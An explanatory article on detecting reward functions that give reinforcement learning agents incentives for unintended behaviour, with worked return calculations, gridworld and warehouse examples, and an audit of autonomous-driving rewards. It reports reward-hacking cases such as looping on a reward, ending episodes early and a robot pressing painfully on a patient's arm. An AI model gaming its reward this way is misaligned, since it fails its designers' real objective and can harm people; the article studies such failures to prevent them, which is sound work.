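# Detecting reward functions that incentivise unintended behaviour in reinforcement learning

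## Reward functions, returns and three kinds of unintended behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes how it acts to get a higher total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and in many applications a person writes it by hand. The method is appealing for problems such as robot walking, video games and, more recently, training language models, largely because nobody has to tell the agent which action is right at each moment.

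A reward function must give the highest return to the behaviour the designer wants. Otherwise, an agent may collect more reward by standing still, crashing at once or circling one spot than by doing its task. These faults are often visible before training, because the reward function and the rules of the environment together determine the return from each behaviour.

### A small navigation task

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool built around a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom right. The grid has two pits and two walls. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit and −0.1 for an ordinary step.

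The cell that the agent occupies is the state, and the four moves are the actions. A terminal state ends the run, after which the agent receives no further reward. Here the goal and both pits are terminal. An episode is one run from the start to a terminal state, or to the time limit if there is one. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of such a task, consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

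In Jueng's grid every move has its intended effect, so a fixed list of eight moves would solve the task. But in the grid in Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and veers to each side with probability 0.1. A robot following a fixed list there can end up in many different cells, most of which the list doesn't cover. The robot needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every state.

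### Return and expected return

One episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions, and with it a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The return of the trajectory is their sum, with later rewards weighted down:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. The shortest route through Jueng's grid takes eight moves. The first seven each earn −0.1 and the last earns +10, for a return of 9.3. At γ = 0.95, the tool's default, the same route has a return of 6.38, because the +10 arrives on the eighth move and is discounted to about 6.98.

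Gao gives several reasons for discounting. People tend to prefer a reward sooner rather than later. The process may also end before a later reward arrives, so γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of stopping at each step. And if a task can go on forever, two quite different policies may both have infinite undiscounted sums of reward, whereas their discounted sums are finite and can be compared. Many researchers, however, discount only because it helps the learning algorithm, and do not regard the discount as part of the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses discounting in its agents but not in its environments. This choice affects the results of checking a reward function, as an example below will show.

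Where chance plays a part, the same policy has a different return from one episode to the next, and the quantity to compare is the average. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this expected return as

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

where π is the policy and E stands for the average over all the trajectories that π can produce, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the floor of Jueng's grid were slippery, so that an agent heading for the goal got there by the shortest route in nine episodes out of ten and slid into a pit on its fourth move in the tenth. Without discounting, the successful episodes return 9.3 and the failed one −10.3, and the expected return is 0.9 × 9.3 + 0.1 × (−10.3) = 7.34. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over many sampled episodes is an unbiased estimate of it.

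J puts all policies in order. Training pushes the agent towards the top of that order, whatever happens to be there.

### The true objective and the definition of an incentive

The true objective is what the designer wants, and the reward function is an attempt to write it down. Leike and colleagues built a set of small test environments in which the two can differ. Each has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which the agent never sees and which scores its behaviour by what the designers wanted. In one environment, the agent gets +50 for reaching a goal and −1 for every step, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box to a place from which the agent cannot move it back. R contains nothing about the box, but R* subtracts 5 points if it is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is stuck in a corner. The shortest route therefore has the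 higher return under R, while a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable scores better under R*. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, which became fairly good at earning reward under R but did badly on R* in the environments where the two functions differ.

Outside a test bed of this kind, R* usually exists only implicitly, in what the designer would approve of. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a specified reward function can differ from R*. It can give the right considerations the wrong relative weights, use the wrong quantity to capture a concept, or measure the right quantity over too narrow a domain.

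With these terms in place, an incentive has an exact meaning. A reward function gives an incentive for an unintended behaviour when

J(unintended behaviour) > J(intended behaviour)

Whether a reward function incentivises an undesirable behaviour depends only on how that behaviour's return compares with the returns of the alternatives. A positive reward for the behaviour doesn't create an incentive if the intended behaviour earns a higher return, and a penalised behaviour can still be incentivised if every alternative is penalised more heavily. The definition doesn't depend on what any agent has learned, so a reward function can contain an incentive even if nobody has trained an agent on it.

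Both returns depend on the environment as well as on R. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward in a way that fails the true objective. It sorts them by whether the scoring rule is flawed or the environment contains a glitch or omission that lets the agent bypass the challenge, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction does not affect the comparison of returns, because a usable glitch raises J just as a badly chosen bonus does. It does affect the repair, because a designer would change the reward if the scoring rule were flawed but fix the simulator if the environment were at fault.

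### Idling, ending the episode and looping

Three patterns of unintended behaviour recur often enough to treat separately.

Idling means doing nothing, or staying where no reward is lost, instead of attempting the task. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) gives a deliberately faulty example on another five-by-five grid. The agent can step forward or turn by 90 degrees. Reaching the goal gives +1, each step forward gives −1, and turning gives 0. Any route of more than a couple of steps therefore has a negative return, which is worse than turning on the spot. The trained agent spins in place and never reaches the goal. The designer presumably meant the step penalty to encourage short routes.

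An agent has an incentive to end the episode on purpose, or self-destruct, when continuing is likely to bring negative reward, because a terminal state prevents further losses. Irpan (2018) describes a colleague's agent that was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode, and the colleague had set no penalty for it. Negative reward was plentiful and positive reward hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and receive a reward of 0. Irpan says that this account is second-hand, but the arithmetic behind it is sound, and *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) cites a similar case in which an agent died on purpose before entering a video game level where points were at first harder to score.

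Looping means repeatedly collecting a reward that the designer expected the agent to collect once on the way to something else. The best-known case is a boat-racing agent that gathers power-ups instead of finishing the race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses another, from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The reward function was a trained model that rewarded the agent for reaching states from which success looked likely, including the top rung of the ladder. Completing the level ends the game and stops all reward, but the agent could keep collecting reward on the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely.

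Many bad incentives fit none of these patterns. Irpan also describes a robot arm that was supposed to lift a block. Its reward was based on the height of the block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over. For all bad incentives, the test is whether the unwanted behaviour has a higher expected return than the intended behaviour.

### Bad incentives and learning failures

An agent can do the wrong thing even when its reward function gives the intended behaviour the highest return, because training may fail to find that behaviour. A faulty reward function and failed training need different fixes, but a video of the agent can look the same in both cases.

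Jueng demonstrates this by changing only the reward for falling into a pit in the grid described above. The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every cell and corrects one of these estimates after each move. Jueng compares the result with that of value iteration, which, for small enough tasks, computes the best possible policy exactly.

With the pit reward raised from −10 to +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs, even though reaching the goal still gave a higher return. Jueng reports having first read this as a clear case of a bad reward. The nearest pit is four moves from the start, so going there brings three steps at −0.1 and then the pit reward, for a discounted return of about 4.0. Reaching the goal gives 6.38, and value iteration still sends the agent there. Q-learning didn't learn to reach the goal because the pit is half as far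 away and ends the episode. The agent kept falling in before it had found the goal, so the goal's higher value rarely reached the estimates for cells near the start.

With the pit reward at +20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs. This time the policy from value iteration also ends in a pit, because the pit has a return of 16.86.

| Reward for a pit | Return from the nearest pit (γ = 0.95) | Return from the goal (γ = 0.95) | What the agent learned | Diagnosis |
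|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | No fault |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to a pit | Learning failure |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to a pit | Bad incentive |

Setting the two returns equal gives the pit reward at which the diagnosis changes. For a pit reward P, the pit route returns −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³P, or −0.285 + 0.857P. This equals the goal route's return of 6.38 at P = 7.774, the threshold that Jueng found by numerical search. Without discounting, the pit route returns P − 0.3 and the goal route returns 9.3, so the threshold rises to 9.6. A pit reward of 9 is therefore a bad incentive at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 1, so the result of a check has to include the discount factor used.

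The +5 case is a learning failure, but +5 is still a poor reward for a pit. It ranks falling in above wandering for a while and finding nothing, and it clearly made the task harder to learn. Restoring the −10 would fix the behaviour, but a designer who then concluded that the old reward function had favoured pits over the goal would be wrong, and might repeat that mistake in a task where the reward is harder to edit.

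How often each problem occurs is less clear. Irpan considers reward hacking the exception and thinks poor local optima, which are behaviours that small changes cannot improve, are much more common. One of Irpan's examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed, which in one run learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that falling forward at first earned more than standing still, that a backflip then earned slightly more, and that sliding along upside down was then easier to learn than getting up and running. Irpan's view of how common each problem is dates from 2018 and is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a count. For language models, by contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts more emphasis on the reward, which it calls the most under-suspected cause of failed training runs.

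Readers often cannot tell from published results how much of a policy's bad behaviour came from the reward function and how much from imperfect training. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from research on autonomous driving. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, eight added rewards for behaviour thought to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane, but only three of those eight reported the return that their trained policies achieved. For the other five, as Knox and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to bad behaviour such as frequent collisions.

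Where returns are available, a first diagnosis can compare the agent's expected return with that of one example of the intended behaviour, perhaps from a human driver or a hand-written controller, scored with the same reward function. This does not require the best possible policy. If the agent's return is higher, the reward function favours its behaviour over the example. If the example's return is higher, the agent has missed a higher-scoring behaviour that was available to it, although a third behaviour, less desirable than either, might outscore both.

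### What a check needs and what it returns

Any check starts with the reward function and the details that turn rewards into returns: the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. These are easy to leave out. Knox and colleagues studied ten driving papers closely and found that only one described all of them thoroughly. For the other nine, they had to get the missing details by correspondence.

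A check also needs a way to determine what follows from each action. In a small task, this can be a complete model with every transition probability, which allows exact returns to be calculated by value iteration or by hand. In a larger task, it is a simulator, and the returns are averages over sampled episodes. The third input is a set of candidate behaviours to compare. It should contain the intended behaviour and the unintended ones that the designer can think of. Standing still, ending the episode at once and repeatedly collecting the reward that is easiest to repeat take little effort to include every time.

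Some checks also use a trained policy, because training can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to list. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* trains agents on nine faulty reward functions across four environments, then scores them on the true reward functions. This requires a true reward function that a computer can evaluate. A designer who had one could usually have trained on it directly, so in ordinary use a person has to judge the trained agent's behaviour instead.

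The simplest result is a ranking of the candidates by expected return, with the size of the gaps. A check may also return a threshold, like the 7.774 above, from which the designer can see how close the ranking is to changing. Or it may return a counterexample, a pair of behaviours that the reward function puts in the wrong order. One counterexample is enough to establish a fault. A check that finds no fault rules one out only among the listed candidates, unless the task is small enough for value iteration to compare them with every other policy.

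## Comparing the expected return of intended and unintended behaviour

For a simple task, a designer can do the basic check on paper, in five steps:

1. List the intended behaviour and the cheap alternatives to it: idling, ending the episode at once and looping.
2. Turn each behaviour into a concrete trajectory, with a number of steps, the rewards and penalties along the way, and the event that ends it.
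3. Calculate the expected return of each behaviour.
4. Rank the behaviours by expected return, and compare this ranking with the one the designer wants.
5. Set the expected returns of two behaviours equal, and solve for the reward value or the probability at which their order changes.

The fifth step is useful even when the ranking comes out right, because the designer has usually had to guess some of the probabilities.

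### A delivery robot

Suppose that a robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse, which takes 20 moves. It receives a reward of +10 for the delivery, −0.1 for each move, −50 for a collision and 0 for standing still. A collision ends the episode. For simplicity, we assume that any collision happens on the tenth move, and we ignore discounting.

A successful delivery returns 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8. A trip that ends in a collision returns −10 × 0.1 − 50 = −51. Idling returns 0. The other simple alternatives do worse than idling, since driving around without delivering loses 0.1 per move and driving straight into the nearest shelf returns −50.1 at best. Idling is therefore the only alternative that could plausibly match the expected return of the intended behaviour.

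If q is the probability of a collision, attempting the delivery has an expected return of

J(attempt) = 8(1 − q) − 51q = 8 − 59q

An attempt has a positive expected return as long as the collision risk q is below 8/59, or about 13.6%. The expected return is 5.05 at a collision risk of 5% and −3.8 at 20%, where the robot does better by never moving.

The designer's aims determine whether a threshold of 13.6% is a fault. It may be too low in a simulator, where collisions harm nobody, if the designer wants a clumsy robot to keep trying. It is far too high in a warehouse full of people, because a robot that hits something on one trip in ten has a higher expected return than one that stays put.

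The designer can solve for the other values in the same way. At a collision risk of 20%, attempting the delivery has a higher expected return than idling if the delivery reward is above 14.75, or if the collision penalty is below 31. Penalising the robot for standing still would also change the order, though a large enough penalty makes an early collision attractive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the threshold collision risk falls from 13.6% to about 7.2%, because the delivery reward arrives ten moves later than the collision penalty and so shrinks more.

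### Indifference points

Knox and colleagues put this kind of threshold in a general form. Take three trajectories, A, B and C, where C is better than B and B is better than A. B is what happens if the agent declines a gamble, C is winning the gamble and A is losing it. According to the continuity axiom of utility theory, the formal study of preferences between uncertain outcomes, there is some probability p of winning at which a rational agent would be indifferent between taking the gamble and declining it. At that probability,

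G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Subtracting G(A) from both sides gives G(B) − G(A) = p[G(C) − G(A)], and therefore

p = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)]

For the robot, A is the collision, B is idling and C is the delivery, so p = (0 + 51)/(8 + 51) = 51/59, or about 0.864. The reward function favours moving only if the robot succeeds on at least 86.4% of its trips, which is equivalent to the 13.6% threshold for collisions.

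The ratio of successes to failures at the indifference point is often easier to interpret:

p/(1 − p) = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(B)]

The numerator is what the agent loses if the gamble fails, and the denominator is what it gains if the gamble succeeds. The robot loses 51 or gains 8, so the gamble breaks even at one collision for every 6.4 deliveries. The collision penalty of 50 is meaningful only relative to the other rewards, such as the 10 for a delivery, so multiplying every reward by 100 would leave p unchanged. A designer who wanted at least 1,000 deliveries per collision would have to raise the loss to 8,000, which means a collision penalty of 7,999 if nothing else changes.

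For vehicles, Knox and colleagues convert p to a distance:

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

The 0.5 accounts for the failed trip, which covers half the route before the collision. If each of the robot's moves covers one metre, the robot travels (6.375 + 0.5) × 20 = 137.5 metres per collision. A warehouse manager can judge that figure without understanding reward functions, perhaps by comparing it with the collision record of human forklift drivers.

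The method also works outside driving. B should be something the agent can bring about with certainty, which is often inaction. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which one safe action finishes the level. The agent can take that action immediately or first go after extra points and risk running out of time. The indifference point is then the probability of getting back in time above which going after the points has the higher expected return.

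### Reward functions for autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues applied these comparisons to published research. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten of these, all published from 2017 to 2020, to examine closely.

For each reward function, they estimated the return of three trajectories: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, a car that stays parked, and a drive that arrives safely. They assumed that all stakeholders would prefer a parked car to a certain collision. They excluded one of the ten papers because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. Of the remaining nine reward functions, seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car.

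| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving, rewarded mainly for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, rewarded for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving, rewarded mainly for distance covered | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
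| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The article reports a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd task, but the reward function it describes gives about −2,342. The table uses the latter value, which also reproduces the article's indifference point.

In most of the seven failures, the car earns reward many times a second for moving well, while the collision penalty applies only once. In the roundabout task, for example, the car can earn 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, and it loses 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. By the time it crashes halfway round, it has collected more than 600 points. The collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5 for crashing to return less than staying parked. In the task with a target speed, the collision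 penalty is 1, which the car can earn back in a tenth of a second of good driving. In the motion planner task, by contrast, the collision penalty of 50 is large compared with most of the other rewards, but a parked car loses so much for failing to reach the desired speed that almost any other behaviour has a higher return.

The racing game is a special case because people don't expect a game to meet the safety standards of a real road. Excluding it leaves six failures out of eight.

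The two reward functions that passed each have an indifference point, the probability of success p at which setting off and staying still have the same expected return. At the intersection, the car receives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a stationary car runs into the 20-second time limit. This gives p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83, so setting off has the higher expected return even if almost one crossing in six ends in a collision. On the route of about 20 metres, this is equivalent to 0.11 km per collision. The crowd task requires a higher success rate, with p = 0.96 and 1.02 km per collision.

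For comparison, they plotted estimates for American drivers, including a rough figure for 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for driving through a crowd, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many minor collisions, and the drunk-driving figure is the age group's crash rate multiplied by 37 to account for the added risk. Both are approximate, but neither is likely to be wrong by a factor of 2,000.

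Under all nine reward functions in the table, arriving safely has the highest return of the three outcomes. The fault appears when the car cannot reliably drive safely, because it is still learning, the road is icy or the situation is unfamiliar. The intended behaviour is then to stay parked, as human drivers sometimes do in severe weather, but seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return for setting off, even if a crash is certain.

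The returns also depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues assumed near-ideal driving up to the crash, and a 1 km route where a paper did not allow a better estimate. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. That seems right for most of the seven failures, given the size of the gaps. They calculated no returns for the nine papers they did not examine closely, but after reading the reward functions they suspected a similar proportion of failures.

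### Eight checks and the strength of their verdicts

Comparing a crash with a parked car is one of eight checks in the article. According to the article, failing any of the first five identifies a problem with the reward function, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards guide how the agent behaves, and the designer has no good argument that this is harmless | Flaw |
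| 2. Preference order | The reward function reverses a preference on which people agree | Flaw |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point differs from the risk that people would accept | Flaw |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a pattern of unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | Flaw |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward | Flaw |
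| 6. Redundant attributes | Two or more terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward function until a particular agent performed well | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | The reward function, ending conditions, discount factor or length of a time step is missing | Warning |

Reward shaping adds reward to guide learning, on top of the reward for the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, and thought that 2 more arguably did. Examples include rewards for overtaking, steering straight and keeping a distance from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for driving well, and each can discourage good driving in some situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Some forms of shaping are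 mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Only two of the eight acknowledged using shaping. One of those, on the racing game, reported that its cars took poor lines through corners partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

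When a trained agent does something undesirable, the designer can check for a loophole by estimating the return of that trajectory, changing the trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and estimating the return again. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspected that trial and error had already removed them, since a designer who sees a car drive in circles will usually change the reward.

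The article accepts trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for correcting the reward function when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of the task. It warns against tuning the reward function to make one agent look good. The result may suit only the learning algorithm and training length used at the time, and nobody knows what behaviour it will encourage with others. All eight papers whose authors described their design process had used some form of trial and error.

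A missing attribute is an outcome that does not affect the reward. If the reward function measures progress but not passenger comfort, it does not penalise hard braking. The authors judged that all ten reward functions they examined closely lacked at least one attribute that driving needs, though they call this exercise highly subjective. A redundant attribute counts the same outcome more than once. If a car is penalised for a collision and again for the cost of repairs, damage to the car counts twice. That may be harmless, but it makes the combined effect of the two terms harder to understand.

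The distinction between a flaw and a warning is less firm than it appears in the table. In an earlier preprint of the same study, a missing attribute was only a warning. The preference check gives the clearest result, as long as people agree on which of the two trajectories is better. It doesn't measure how serious a fault is, except when one trajectory is strongly preferred, as with the parked car. The shaping check requires deciding whether a reward describes an outcome or a means of reaching it, and the risk check requires someone to set a figure for acceptable risk.

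### Collision penalties and agents that stay still

One reason to keep the collision penalty low is that a policy crashes often early in training. With a realistic penalty, driving this unsafely may have a lower expected return than not moving, so the learning algorithm settles on not moving. It then gathers no more driving experience, and the policy never improves. On this view, a lenient reward function is necessary in practice, and comparing it with human safety standards is unfair.

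Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they attribute it to training, not to how the task is defined. The agent could start with a reasonably good policy, so that it doesn't crash often enough to be deterred. They add that a lenient penalty works only for a particular level of skill. As the agent improves, the penalty has to increase to keep discouraging collisions, but a reward function meant to define the task should not depend on how well the agent currently performs it.

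They propose setting the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable real-world risk, but starting training with a smaller one. The designer then gradually raises the penalty to its true value. This is temporary reward shaping, and once it ends, the agent trains on the true reward function alone.

For the delivery robot, attempting a delivery beats idling as long as the collision penalty is below 8(1 − q)/q − 1. This limit is 11 when the robot collides on 40% of its trips (q = 0.4), 71 at 10%, and 791 at 1%. A designer who wants the robot to move only when the risk is below 1% could therefore set the true penalty at 791, start training at about 10, and raise the penalty as collisions become rarer. If the penalty rises faster than the robot improves, idling becomes the better choice again.

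The reply is convincing as an argument about what a reward function should express, but it is weaker as practical advice because the article proposes the gradual increase without testing it. The article lists as future work an experiment to show that agents can learn to drive from reward functions that pass the first three checks. Whether an agent gets stuck also depends on how much it explores.

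### Applying the checks to newer reward functions

Driving researchers still design rewards in ways that Knox and colleagues criticised. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a dozen works that use the simplest safety reward, a penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among the common reward terms in research using CARLA, a popular simulator of city driving. Rewarding a car for pointing along the lane is shaping by the standard above. Smooth steering is a more debatable case, since passengers care about it.

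Expected returns can be partly compared even with incomplete information. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car +25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The car also earns reward for progress and for driving near a desired speed. Both of these terms are zero for a stationary car, so a car that stays parked gets a return of 0 unless there is a separate penalty for running out of time.

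Let S be the total reward from the speed and progress terms over a full trip. A successful drive returns 25 + S, and a drive that hits another vehicle halfway returns S/2 − 10. If S were negligible, the indifference point would be 10/35, or about 0.29, and the reward function would favour driving even if seven trips in ten ended in a collision. A larger S lowers the indifference point further. Once S is above 20, hitting another vehicle returns more than staying parked, and above 30, so does hitting a pedestrian. This calculation covers only the reward function. Safe reinforcement learning, the approach named in the title, often also limits risk by other means, such as a separate constraint on the policy.

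*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies the basic check to simulated robots. It compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises the reward based on the results. Part of the study examines the reference rewards supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters, both authors of the paper, judged all 9 unnatural.

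The odd movements might have come from training rather than from the reward. To find out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earn about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. Since these two policies involved no training, their high scores must come from the reward function. This does not quite prove that the reward function incentivises the odd movements, because they would also have to outscore ordinary walking or crawling. But it shows that a designer can test a suspicion about a reward function by scripting the suspect behaviour, without waiting for an agent to discover it.

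The same study reports a more dangerous failure. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, a policy scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward evidently gave contact force too little weight or none, which is the kind of error the check for missing attributes is designed to detect.

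### Asking about gambles and repairing the reward

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) combines the preference check with the risk check. In its driving example, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A designer who compares only these three outcomes will find them in the right order. But a car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car.

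Muslimani and colleagues' method lets a person judge such mixtures directly. If the reward function favours driving with a crash on one trip in ten, and the person would rather leave the car parked, they have found a fault without having to name an acceptable level of risk. The method also replaces the yes-or-no result of the earlier checks with a score for how far the reward function and the person agree.

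Part of this work can be automated. CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds of training. When the language model proposes a new reward function, CARD checks whether it ranks the successful trajectories above the failed ones before training an agent on it. The check takes little computation, but it only uses behaviour from earlier agents, so it misses loopholes that none of them found. CARD also did not consistently outperform the other methods in the benchmark, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screening.

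After finding a misranked pair, the designer must decide how to change the reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a correction term, learned from people's preferences, to the original reward function. The method keeps this term close to zero where the original already ranks a pair correctly, to avoid damaging a part of the reward that works. Misranked pairs are harder because either raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the other's would fix the ranking.

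The choice between these two repairs affects risk. In the roundabout task, the crash returns 601.5, the parked car −50 and the safe drive 1,225. Raising the parked car to 700 corrects the order and gives an indifference point of 0.16, while lowering the crash to −100 corrects it with an indifference point of 0.04. Both repaired reward functions pass the preference check, but under either one, driving can still have a higher expected return than parking when the car crashes on most of its trips.

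*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a three-step process intended to prevent such faults when the reward function is first written. First, the designer asks why each stated goal matters until only fundamental objectives remain. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time. Second, the designer finds measurable quantities for these objectives and draws a graph of the causal links between them. Third, an algorithm uses the graph to select the lowest-cost set that covers everything of interest, which is meant to remove redundant terms.

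The third step sets the weights by repeatedly asking a person which of two hypothetical outcomes they prefer. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. In the warehouse, a designer might say that 100 deliveries are not worth one collision. With the other values as before, the deliveries are worth 800 in total, so the collision penalty must be more than 799. The algorithm chooses each question to rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms in the reward.

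This reverses the indifference calculation, using the person's tolerance for risk to determine the penalty. One advantage is that the reward function fits every answer the person has given. But the answers have to be consistent with each other, and people may find it hard to say how many deliveries a collision is worth. The process also assumes that the designer knows the causal relationships between the measured quantities and that a weighted sum of those quantities is an adequate reward function. Shi and Knox present only the process and its theory, so how well it works with real designers is still unknown.

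## Rewards that make an agent end its episode or refuse to end it

In the warehouse example, standing still carried no penalty, so the robot could wait whenever a delivery looked too risky. Many reward functions instead give the agent a penalty or a positive reward at every step. Because the agent receives no reward after a terminal state, a per-step penalty can give it an incentive to end the episode by any means available, and a positive per-step reward can give it an incentive to put off even a successful finish.

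### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose that a designer adds a constant k to every reward. Without discounting, the return of an episode with N steps becomes

G′(τ) = G(τ) + kN(τ)

Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy can produce gives

J′(π) = J(π) + kL(π)

where L(π) is the expected length of an episode under π. The gap between two policies is then

J′(π₁) − J′(π₂) = J(π₁) − J(π₂) + k[L(π₁) − L(π₂)]

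If both policies have the same expected length, the last term is zero and no constant can change their order. This is true of every pair of policies when all episodes have the same fixed length. It is also true in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1, because the constant adds k/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. If the expected lengths differ, a large enough constant in one direction always reverses the order. The two policies tie at

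k = [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / [L(π₂) − L(π₁)]

With discounting, the same argument works if L is the average of (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). A constant bonus therefore lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the added reward won't change which policies are optimal.

In Jueng's grid, the shortest route to the goal takes 8 moves and returns 9.3 without discounting, while the nearest pit takes 4 moves and returns −10.3. Adding a constant k to every reward makes the two returns equal when k = 19.6/(4 − 8) = −4.9. If the designer subtracts 5 from every reward, the goal returns −30.7 and the pit −30.3, so the agent gets a higher return by jumping into the pit. If the designer adds more than 0.1 to every reward, ordinary steps have positive rewards, and the best policy is to wander and reach the goal as late as the time limit allows. Neither change affects the 20-point difference between the goal reward and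 the pit reward.

### The 4×3 grid world

A textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig shows how strongly the step reward can affect an agent's behaviour. In Gao's version, a robot starts in the top left corner of a grid with three rows and four columns. A wall fills the second cell of the middle row. The right-hand column has two exits, one worth −1 in the middle row and one worth +1 in the bottom row. The robot starts four moves from the −1 exit and five from the +1 exit. Every other cell gives the same step reward R, and a move veers to one side or the other 20% of the time.

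| Step reward R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, at the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to +1, with a small remaining risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into −1, however long this takes |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

In the harshest range, the robot travels from the start along the top row and down into the −1 exit. Gao's diagram shows one exception, the cell directly beside that exit, from which the robot turns towards +1. Solving the grid for other values of R shows that this exception applies only when R is between about −1.65 and −1.6284. At lower values, the robot takes the −1 exit from that cell too.

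When the step reward is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, a robot at the start still chooses the safer of two equally short routes. But if it is further along the top row, it goes down past the −1 exit instead of turning back. At −0.04, it turns back even from the top right corner. Between −0.0221 and 0, a robot beside the −1 exit repeatedly drives into the wall on its other side, because it can then slip only up or down, never into the exit, and each wasted step loses almost no reward. With a positive step reward, the robot avoids both exits and can move freely elsewhere.

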